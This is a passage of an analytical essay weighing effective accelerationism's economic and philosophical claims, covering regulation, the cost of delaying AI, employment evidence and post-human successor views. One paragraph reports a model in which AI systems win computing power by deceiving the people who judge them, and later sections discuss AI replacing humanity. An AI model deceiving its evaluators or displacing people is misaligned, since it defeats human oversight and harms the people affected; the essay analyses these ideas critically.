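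Leaded petrol was a real example of this, because drivers got smoother engines while other people's children breathed the lead. *Effective obfuscation*, an essay by the technology critic Molly White in Citation Needed, lists climate change, online radicalisation and surveillance as more recent harms from building first and fixing problems later. White also points out that the philosophy suits people who profit from technology, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't show that it is false.

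Andreessen replies that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created, and that the Soviet Union treated its environment far worse than the United States did. The Soviet example counts against central planning, but not against pollution laws in a market economy. Technology did help with car exhaust, through the catalytic converter. But American manufacturers fitted converters to meet legal limits on emissions, and the government required filling stations to offer unleaded fuel because lead ruins converters.

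A better solution for someone who likes markets is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. A tax of 0.3 would cut the polluters' fitness to 0.9, and the clean companies would then take over through ordinary competition, without anyone planning the industry. Officials will probably estimate the harm badly, as accelerationists can object, but having no tax treats the harm as zero.

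Harris describes a similar problem for AI systems that design their own successors, when people decide which systems get computing power. If a system can win more of it by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge it, selection will favour both. Harris suggests rewarding systems for their performance on well-defined tasks rather than for how they impress people. His model leaves out communication and strategy among AIs, so it does not settle whether competition between them would be a safeguard, as some accelerationists hope.

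### Losses that cannot be undone

Businesses in a market learn from failure. When a restaurant closes, its owner and rivals learn something about what customers want, and the loss is small. This works only if failures leave someone alive to learn from them. If each round of experiments has a 1 per cent chance of ending the whole process, the process has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred rounds, however much it improves in the meantime. In Harris's model, too, the average fitness of AI systems can converge to its maximum while the harm from one catastrophic system outweighs all the benefits.

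Accelerationists mostly reply that such catastrophes are very unlikely. They also argue, building on the point in the *Notes* about corruption at the top of a hierarchy, that a bad decision by one company affects that company's customers, while a bad decision by a national or world regulator affects everyone at once and may be hard to reverse. This argument is strong when harm stays local, but when harm can spread, as with an engineered virus, central control has the advantage, because the outcome depends on the most careless participant and every additional participant adds to the risk. The case for many independent attempts is therefore much stronger for medical software than for anything that could cause a pandemic.

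### Regulation, variety and capture

Some regulations reduce variety, such as a licence that only three companies can obtain. But antitrust law can preserve variety by stopping a dominant company from buying up its rivals, and liability law lets companies try what they like provided that they pay for the damage. Verdon himself accepts liability for people who deploy AI. However, a company worth $50 million cannot pay for a $10 billion disaster, so its owners have no financial reason to care about damage beyond the first $50 million.

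Accelerationists' main argument against proposed regulation is that it risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Regulators often depend on large companies for technical information, and officials may hope to work for them later. Large companies may also welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one with $5 million. Andreessen lists regulatory capture among the enemies of techno-optimism, and his firm later campaigned for "Little Tech".

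The concern about regulatory capture is legitimate, and it is a good reason to distrust rules that the leading AI companies propose for themselves. Legislators can partly address it by exempting small companies, or by applying a rule only to models that cost more than a certain amount to train. But capture can also produce rules that are too weak. A company with enough influence to write a regulation in its own favour may well have enough to prevent one, and wealthy investors' opposition to regulation deserves the same suspicion.

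The founders also apply their argument to government. In a footnote in the *Notes*, they welcome "network states", proposed online communities that would become self-governing, because competition among them for members and capital would show which kinds of government work. By the same reasoning, fifty American states with different AI laws would be a useful experiment. An accelerationist might answer that a company selling nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so that state's law would in effect apply across the country.

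### Markets that concentrate

Competition can also use up the variety it depends on. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains that, with constant fitnesses, selection ends when the fittest type has taken over and the variance reaches zero. New variants come from mutation in biology and from new companies in a market, if those companies can enter. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), and the leaders can use their revenue to pay for the next one.

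Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", since high prices attract competitors. This often happens, and new technology has brought down many dominant companies. But it depends on competitors being able to enter easily, which a market does not guarantee. Accelerationists can point to AI models that developers publish for anyone to modify, which let a newcomer build a product without training a model from scratch. This keeps many companies in the business of applying AI, but they still depend on someone else being willing to pay for training and give away the result.

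Hayek's work gives little support to concentrated markets. He called monopoly the "halfway house" between central planning and competition, because it leaves planning to an organised industry. If three companies decided how most people could use AI, they would face much the same knowledge problem as a government planning ministry.

### The post-growth critique

The most developed recent objection comes from O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), a group of mostly ecological economists. Their paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, criticises effective accelerationism by name for "blind faith in markets". AI researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and the paper argues that the economy has an alignment problem too. Markets respond more to people's ability to pay than to their needs, and advertising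 shapes what people want. Companies racing for profit have reasons to neglect safety. More efficient technology may not reduce resource use either, because people consume more when costs fall.

They therefore think the economy should aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits rather than to grow. Their proposals include capping the energy that data centres use, imposing Pigouvian taxes on activities that harm others, and converting the main AI laboratories into non-profit bodies. They would also govern AI as a global commons through many overlapping authorities, an approach taken from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. This last proposal is a useful correction to the *Notes*, which deal mostly with markets and top-down control.

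The critique is better on incentives than on remedies. O'Neill and colleagues say that building AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth, but a company's desire for profit does not automatically become its model's goal. A country that gave up growth would not end the race unless its rivals did too. Accelerationists would add that caps on computing power let someone decide who may use it, the kind of control they fear most.

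Their most interesting claim is that AGI might overcome the old objection that planners cannot do the necessary calculations. This would not have persuaded Hayek, who thought the difficulty lay in collecting the knowledge, not in calculating with it. But an AI system that talked to millions of people every day might collect a good deal of that knowledge. The founders' argument is more vulnerable than Hayek's. They argue that planning fails because planners need models that humans can understand, but they also want to build machines without that limit, which would remove one of their own objections to planning. Their warning about corruption at the top would apply with more force, because whoever controlled such a planner would control the economy. O'Neill and colleagues would have citizens vote on options that the AI prepares, but whoever decides how it prepares them would still have a great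 deal of power.

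## The argument from growth and the cost of delay

Most people who want faster AI development would argue from economic growth rather than from thermodynamics or Fisher's theorem. They would say that growth has made people richer and healthier, that new technology keeps it going, and that slowing AI down holds back cures and incomes that other people need. This is the accelerationists' most persuasive argument and the easiest to test, because it can be quantified.

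### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen made the argument twice in 2023. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote a 7,000-word essay in June because he thought a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. The essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), starts from the claim that intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, from health and income to parenting. Andreessen argues that AI would give everyone more intelligence by providing a tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and an adviser for every leader. Productivity would grow much faster, and new medicines would follow. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation".

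In the rest of the June essay, he responds to five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality or help bad people do harm. He accepts only the last, and would deal with it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence. He then warns that China will dominate AI, and urges the West to drive the technology into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

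The manifesto of October 2023 turns this into a theory of growth. Andreessen names population, natural resources and technology as the only three sources of growth. He argues that rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so technology is "the only perpetual source of growth", and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He concludes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

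Economists broadly agree with him about technology. Robert Solow estimated in 1957 that technical change explained about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Growth also pays for hospitals, schools and sewers. But "everything good" is an overstatement, because how a society spends its money also matters. Spaniards, for example, live about five years longer than Americans on much lower incomes.

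Andreessen also exaggerates the record. He writes that intelligence has raised the standard of living roughly 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. American output is now about $85,000 per person, so a 10,000-fold rise would mean that people once lived on less than $10 a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the poorest countries, where conditions are not far above those of most of human history. A 50-fold improvement is still enormous, and the argument does not depend on the larger number.

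Andreessen's use of the word "murder" implies that people who delay a useful technology are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. By the same principle, people who rush a dangerous technology are responsible for the deaths it causes. The principle is therefore not a reason to move faster until someone has compared the two death tolls.

### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which comes to roughly 60 million a year. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, that equals the expected deaths from an extra 0.4 percentage points or so of extinction risk.

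This gives a simple test. A year's delay that lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 points saves more lives than it costs, even if only people now alive count. A delay that lowers it by less costs more lives than it saves. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 0.075 points |
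| AI prevents half of deaths | 30 million lives | 0.375 points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million lives | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths, and each person saved gains 10 years | 300 million life-years | 0.09 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths, and 800 billion future people count too | 30 million lives | 0.004 points |

The life-years row is lower because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so extinction would destroy about 320 billion life-years. A cure for ageing, which accelerationists may argue AI could provide, would raise the threshold to no more than 0.75 points. Each person saved would gain centuries, but extinction would also take those centuries from everybody else.

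Future generations matter far more. The figure of 800 billion, about a hundred times the present population, is only an illustration. Any large number has the same effect, because extinction prevents all those lives and a year's delay prevents hardly any of them. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. Andreessen hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, spread over several planets, so he has more to lose from extinction than someone who cares only about people alive today.

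The best reply in favor of speed comes from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can build extremely dangerous technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk for a while. The argument holds only if societies spend the extra wealth on safety in time to prevent a catastrophe.

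The test also needs an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, and this is the number people know least about. Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the year removes a full percentage point and is easily worth it. If it starts at 1 per cent, the year removes 0.1 points and is not worth it. The benefit equals the cost of the delay at a starting risk of 3.75 per cent, so much of the disagreement about pausing is about whether the risk is real. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a formal model of how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be. A badly designed delay could even increase the risk, if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

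New drugs need years of trials, so AI would not halve deaths the moment it arrived. This changes the number of lives lost to a delay less than one might expect, because a year's delay moves every improvement back by a year, and the full loss still occurs, only later. The case for delay is helped by the fact that the pause on training proposed by the Future of Life Institute would have left hospitals and drug companies free to use the models they had. The only lives lost would be those that more powerful models could have saved and existing ones could not.

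### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 journal article, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He began with a rough calculation about AI, and the result surprised him, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

In his simple version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year that people use it, but each year also carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's consumption of about $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6 per cent. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should go ahead. At an annual risk of 2 per cent the cost is 12 per cent, and they should stop at once. (Jones says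 that he made up both risk figures for illustration.)

How long they should continue at the lower risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another increase in consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

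With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption grows by 57 per cent, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4 per cent.

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which society takes the whole risk at once and AI may also lengthen lives. The largest risk worth accepting is:

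| Value of γ | Growth of 10 per cent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, where γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, the most surprising result in the table. In Jones's units, an average American's well-being is now 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich they become. Someone choosing between staying at 6 for ever and gambling on 7 would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver half of the improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

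This weakens the argument that abundance alone justifies the danger. Even if human wants are infinite, as Andreessen says, satisfying each additional want can matter less and less. The last column supports his case better. Longer life does not lose its value the way money does, and if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a society might reasonably accept a risk of more than a quarter. The accelerationists' strongest economic argument is therefore about medicine, and the promise of cheap goods adds little to it.

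When Jones gives future generations much more weight, the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. This result seems even more favourable to accelerationists, but it assumes that the planner must choose between using AI now and never using it. If people could wait 20 years and then use it more safely, later generations would still live longer, and only those who died during the wait would miss out.

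Jones acknowledges this limit and says that it may be best to wait until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error, and that in the corrected version a pause is optimal in some cases where it had not been before. Delaying AI may therefore be better than accepting the risk now, even if the risk would be worth accepting when the only alternative is never to have AI.

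### Bostrom on when to launch

In his 2026 paper on this choice, Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for other work.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

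The figure of 97 per cent is striking, but it says nothing about whether to hurry. For that, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. His assumptions imply a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the rule gives 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes about eight months to fall to that level, which is the delay *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves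 little.

These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes too high a death rate. A rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. He chose it to give the right average life expectancy, but his model applies the same rate at every age, although most people die late in life. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years. With a death rate of 1 per cent, which allows for today's population ageing during the wait, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to about eight and a half years.

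Other assumptions have the opposite effect. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, and people discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's model would favour launching at once in the same case. With a death rate of 1 per cent, it would instead favour waiting about a year and a half.

His later models separate the time before AGI is built from the time after. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Because research is so productive then, it can be worth reaching this stage sooner and pausing there, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause at this stage lasts between a few months and a little over a year.

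In a critical essay, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called Bostrom's position accelerationist and "abhorrent". The label only partly fits the paper. Bostrom does not avow effective accelerationism, and he recommends a pause at the moment when the commercial pressure to launch would be greatest. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But he distrusts pauses for reasons that accelerationists share. A pause might come too early, move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more abruptly when it ended. He thinks a leading company using some of its lead for safety work would carry fewer of these risks than a government ban, although he notes that the leading companies are now only months apart.

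### Productivity, growth and jobs so far

All the calculations above assume that AI will bring very large benefits. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that it might cause "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time". Jones's figure of 10 per cent is five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and he chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Studies from 2025 and early 2026 found gains, but none that large.

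The best results come from single tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. But in a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial was small and its tools date from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. It is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

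Productivity gains on individual tasks have been slow to reach whole companies. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but their pay and hours had hardly changed by the end of 2024, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 1 per cent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

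AI has already affected measured growth through the money that companies spend on it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes much besides AI and the country imports many of the chips. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

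None of this refutes Andreessen's prediction. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and these studies all measured models much weaker than those of late 2026. But there is reason to expect growth to lag behind what AI can do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draws on an economic model in which the tasks that remain hard to automate limit the gains from automating the rest. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, an AI that discovers it instantly shortens the process from ten years to seven. Accelerationists can fairly reply that this is a reason to reform drug trials, but it also means that faster AI development alone may save fewer lives than they assume.

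Jobs are the most disputed part of the evidence. Andreessen says that people who fear mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to make. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 his partner David George used the same argument to call an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, has added that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a large scale.

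They are right about the history of earlier machines and, so far, about total employment. Horowitz's point is weaker than it looks, because the systems of 2012 could label photographs but could not do most office work. Particular groups also show early signs of harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. In the same period, interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom. The study tries to allow for such shocks to individual firms but cannot prove that AI was the cause.

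### Who gains

Total growth could be very high while most people gained little. Andreessen's main reply is that a company makes the most money by selling to as many customers as possible, so useful products become cheap and spread to everyone, as mobile phones did. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Because the rest goes to everyone else, he considers innovation "inherently philanthropic".

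This is a strong reply to the idea that inventors keep all the benefits. But Nordhaus's estimate covers American business from 1948 to 2001, when new machines still needed many people to work with them, and it does not show how the 98 per cent was divided. A worker who loses a $60,000 job and gets a free chatbot benefits from the innovation but is still worse off overall.

Andreessen expects wages to rise too, because employers pay workers according to what they produce, and technology helps them produce more. That holds while machines help people work, but if a machine can do the whole job for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more. Andreessen appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. This implies that people could still find something to sell, but not that they would earn enough to live on.

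The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have made the most discussed version of this objection. They argue that once AI can fully replace labour, wealth will concentrate among those who are richest at the time, and that only a global, progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson accepts their logic but doubts the outcome, because he thinks people will still prefer human company and things made by other people. He is probably right that some such work will survive, but it is unclear whether it could support most of the population.

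Workers could still do well with a shrinking share of national income. Suppose wages fall from 60 per cent of national income to 20 per cent. Total wages would fall by a third if the economy doubled over the same period, but they would double if it grew sixfold. Very fast growth would therefore solve much of the problem by itself, while modest growth with heavy automation would be the worst combination for workers.

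Taxes and public spending could cover the gap in either case, so the objection counts more against Andreessen's politics than against growth. He says in the manifesto that markets are compatible with a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and that they pay for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". If AI did most of the work, people without capital would probably need an income from the state or somebody else to live.

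The risks and benefits of speed also differ from person to person. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones finds that poor people should accept more risk for growth than rich people. With γ at 2, an average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.15 per cent. On these figures, wealthy investors should be among the most cautious people in the debate, at least if they considered only their own consumption.

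## Human benefit or a post-human successor

The economic case for speed assumes that people will be the ones who live longer and earn more. The founders of effective accelerationism are less committed to this assumption. Their texts promote both longer, richer lives for human beings and the spread of intelligence through the universe, whether or not that intelligence is human. These aims are compatible as long as people and machines prosper together, but they conflict if machines ever prosper at people's expense.

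### Who holds which view

Andreessen bases his argument on human benefit, and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* quotes his warning that efforts to slow AI "will cost human lives". By that argument, a future in which machines flourished and people died out would be a failure.

The founders have written in favour of both aims. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes their hope to "increase human flourishing" and carry humanity beyond the Earth. But in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not care whether a mind runs on living tissue or something else. They add that some of them, including Beff Jezos, are "post-humanists", who think that consciousness must move into non-biological material to reach the stars. They recommend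 working directly on the technology to make this possible. They attribute this view only to "parts of e/acc", so a person can adopt the label without sharing the view.

Verdon's later statements offer support for both positions. In December 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI that is "not anchored to anything biological". He said people might "dilute" themselves among large numbers of AI workers, but would do so out of self-interest, because it would make them much more prosperous. He also spoke of a responsibility to future humans. Yet he also predicted that civilisation will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest, which leaves open whether people will be part of it. When Fridman asked about mortality, Verdon said that he was "for death", because the old must make room for the new, and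 that he expected better versions of himself to follow, genetic or otherwise.

His posts as Beff Jezos are less reassuring. In one quoted by Reason, he mocks rivals for building "an artificial god in the human image" and says his own side is instead building a conduit for the "thermodynamic god". This suggests that he does not want AI modelled on human beings.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

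Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by lengthening life or improving memory. The founders use "posthumanists" to mean people who also welcome minds that were never human. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path.

This is unfair to transhumanists. Torres points out in Truthdig that most of them would give up biology too, and Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, has written that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Transhumanists usually care about continuity. They want people alive today, or their descendants, to become the new beings. Torres (2026) makes the same distinction in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, and argues that many people in Silicon Valley who look forward to a posthuman future reject "AI successionism", the view that AI is humanity's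 rightful heir even if people go extinct.

In practice the two groups overlap. Giulio Prisco has called himself an extropian, a follower of a libertarian branch of transhumanism, since the 1990s. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he looked for reasons not to call himself an effective accelerationist and found none. He agreed that minds will eventually need new physical forms, but he also wanted humans to settle the solar system this century.

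### The succession argument

The founders never set out their case for successors in order, but the *Notes* contain all of it:

1. Intelligence or consciousness is what matters, whatever it is made of.
2. Biology limits how far it can spread.
3. Higher intelligence will be conscious.
4. People should therefore welcome non-biological successors and help to create them.

The argument for a post-human successor depends on the claim that only consciousness matters, so that one conscious being can replace another without loss. A weaker claim is easy to accept: if a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter, as a cat's does. But few people believe the stronger claim about anyone they love. For example, a mother can think that all children are equally important and still refuse to exchange her own child for two cleverer ones.

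The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts the strong form. Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Shiller argues resources are finite, and that once artificial creatures can make better use of them, people should "engineer our extinction" by having artificial children instead of natural ones. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person. If a conscious machine could run on 25 watts, the same power would support a hundred machines, and someone who wanted only to maximise the amount of consciousness would choose the machines.

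Some of the accelerationists' fiercest opponents accept a version of this too. Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of halting AI development, as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Yudkowsky disagrees with the founders about the facts, because he expects AI built with present methods to be nothing like those superintelligences.

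The founders also argue from history that if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence would never have emerged. That is true, and people can be glad of it, but it does not follow that the ancestors should have been. Neanderthals had little to gain from the arrival of modern humans. A fork also does not have to replace anything, since the human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago and both still exist.

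The claim that biology limits the spread of intelligence is much stronger. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, and a spacecraft travelling as fast as Voyager 1 would need around 75,000 years to get there. A machine could shut down for the journey. That is a reason to send machines to other stars, but they could go without replacing anybody on Earth. There is also no need to hurry, because the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and a century's delay would use up about one ten-millionth of that time.

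### Whether higher intelligence must be conscious

Most of the argument depends on the claim about consciousness. Truthdig quotes Verdon and a colleague as writing that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome". Yet Verdon would measure the progress of civilisation by its energy use, which doesn't show whether anyone is conscious. The two positions are consistent only if the beings that capture the most energy are always conscious.

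The founders give two reasons for this view in the *Notes*. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, in "a simple phase transition", much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. They also see "no need to worry" about zombies, a philosophers' term for beings that act as if conscious but feel nothing, because they think such beings would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage".

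The best evidence for this comes from animals. Consciousness evolved, and features that evolve are usually useful. It may help an animal combine what it sees, remembers and wants into a single decision, in which case a machine without it might decide less well. But evolution produced only one way of making such decisions, using nerve cells, and engineers may find others, just as they built airliners that fly without flapping their wings. Consciousness could also be a side effect of something useful, as the red colour of blood is a side effect of the iron compound that carries oxygen.

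A more basic problem is that competition acts on behaviour. If a zombie did exactly what a conscious machine did, at the same cost, competition would favour neither. The founders name nothing that only a conscious machine could do, or that it could do more cheaply, so they have not shown that zombies would lose. A company might even prefer the zombie, since there would be no moral objection to overworking it.

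Asking an AI whether it is conscious would not settle the question. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, examined two long conversations in which Shanahan had used a few opening prompts to get Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, to discuss its supposed consciousness. They saw little argument or evidence that could justify taking its claims seriously. They also noted that some developers had trained their models to deny being conscious, while others allowed a more open discussion. Today's models are far more capable, but training still shapes what they say about themselves.

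Verdon's own theory of intelligence is also a problem for the claim. He told Fridman that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences. If so, there is little reason to expect every powerful intelligence to share the feature of human minds that the founders most want to preserve.

Even a conscious successor might not have a life worth living. Evolution produced agony as well as pleasure, and a civilisation of miserable machines would satisfy the claim in the *Notes*.

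Nobody knows whether advanced machines will be conscious, and the founders should find that alarming. Bostrom counts the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe, and the founders' own description of the worst outcome implies that they should agree.

### Three hard cases

Andreessen values human benefit, and the founding texts value the spread of consciousness. Verdon's interviews suggest another version of the doctrine, which values the growth of energy use and intelligence for its own sake. These versions give different answers when people and machines no longer want or need the same things:

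| Case | Human benefit | Spread of consciousness | Growth of energy use and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually replace their own biology | Good, if they choose it and survive it | Good, if they stay conscious | Good, if it makes them more capable |
| Conscious machines displace people against their will | Bad | Good, if there is more consciousness in total | Good, if the machines grow faster |
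| Machines that feel nothing replace people | Bad | The worst possible outcome | Good, if the machines grow faster |

The value of gradual replacement to the people who undergo it depends on whether they survive it. Torres argues that an uploaded mind (a copy of someone's brain running on a computer) would not be that person. If it were, a computer could run two copies, and deleting one would leave the same person both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading an expensive form of suicide. Torres's argument is a good one against copying a brain and destroying the original. It is weaker if a surgeon replaces one failing neuron at a time over thirty years, because there is only ever one patient and no obvious moment at which that patient dies. The choice of method should matter a great deal to someone who wants humans to benefit, but someone who wants only more consciousness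 has no reason to care, as long as the result is conscious.

Fridman asked Verdon about an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that people choose which AIs to run and will choose useful ones, as they did when they bred wolves into dogs. He added that humans with AI are "a very powerful combination", and that it was not clear AI alone would win against it.

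That answer is reasonable as long as people do the choosing and still contribute something. The second condition can lapse, as it did in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Engines are now so strong that a human partner is more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. Verdon is also only predicting that displacement will not happen. If it did happen, and the machines grew faster without people, he would have no grounds to object under his principle that civilisation converges on whatever grows fastest.

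The founders' position contradicts itself when applied to machines that feel nothing. If such machines built a Type II civilisation, they would achieve the kind of progress Verdon wants to measure, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

### The charge of accepting extinction

Ellen Huet, a journalist at Bloomberg News, called some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling", especially Verdon's post-humanism and the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace people as the dominant species. According to a Business Insider headline quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), effective accelerationists "don't care if humans are replaced by AI". That claim is too sweeping because it attributes the views on the founders' website to everyone who uses the label.

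Torres develops the charge furthest, and calls the whole family of views "pro-extinctionism". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres argues that many technologists oppose only final extinction, and hide this by counting posthumans as part of "humanity". Verdon's position is similar, but he is more open about it. According to Truthdig, he wants to minimise risk "to life itself, as a whole", and he says that he does not mean human beings in particular.

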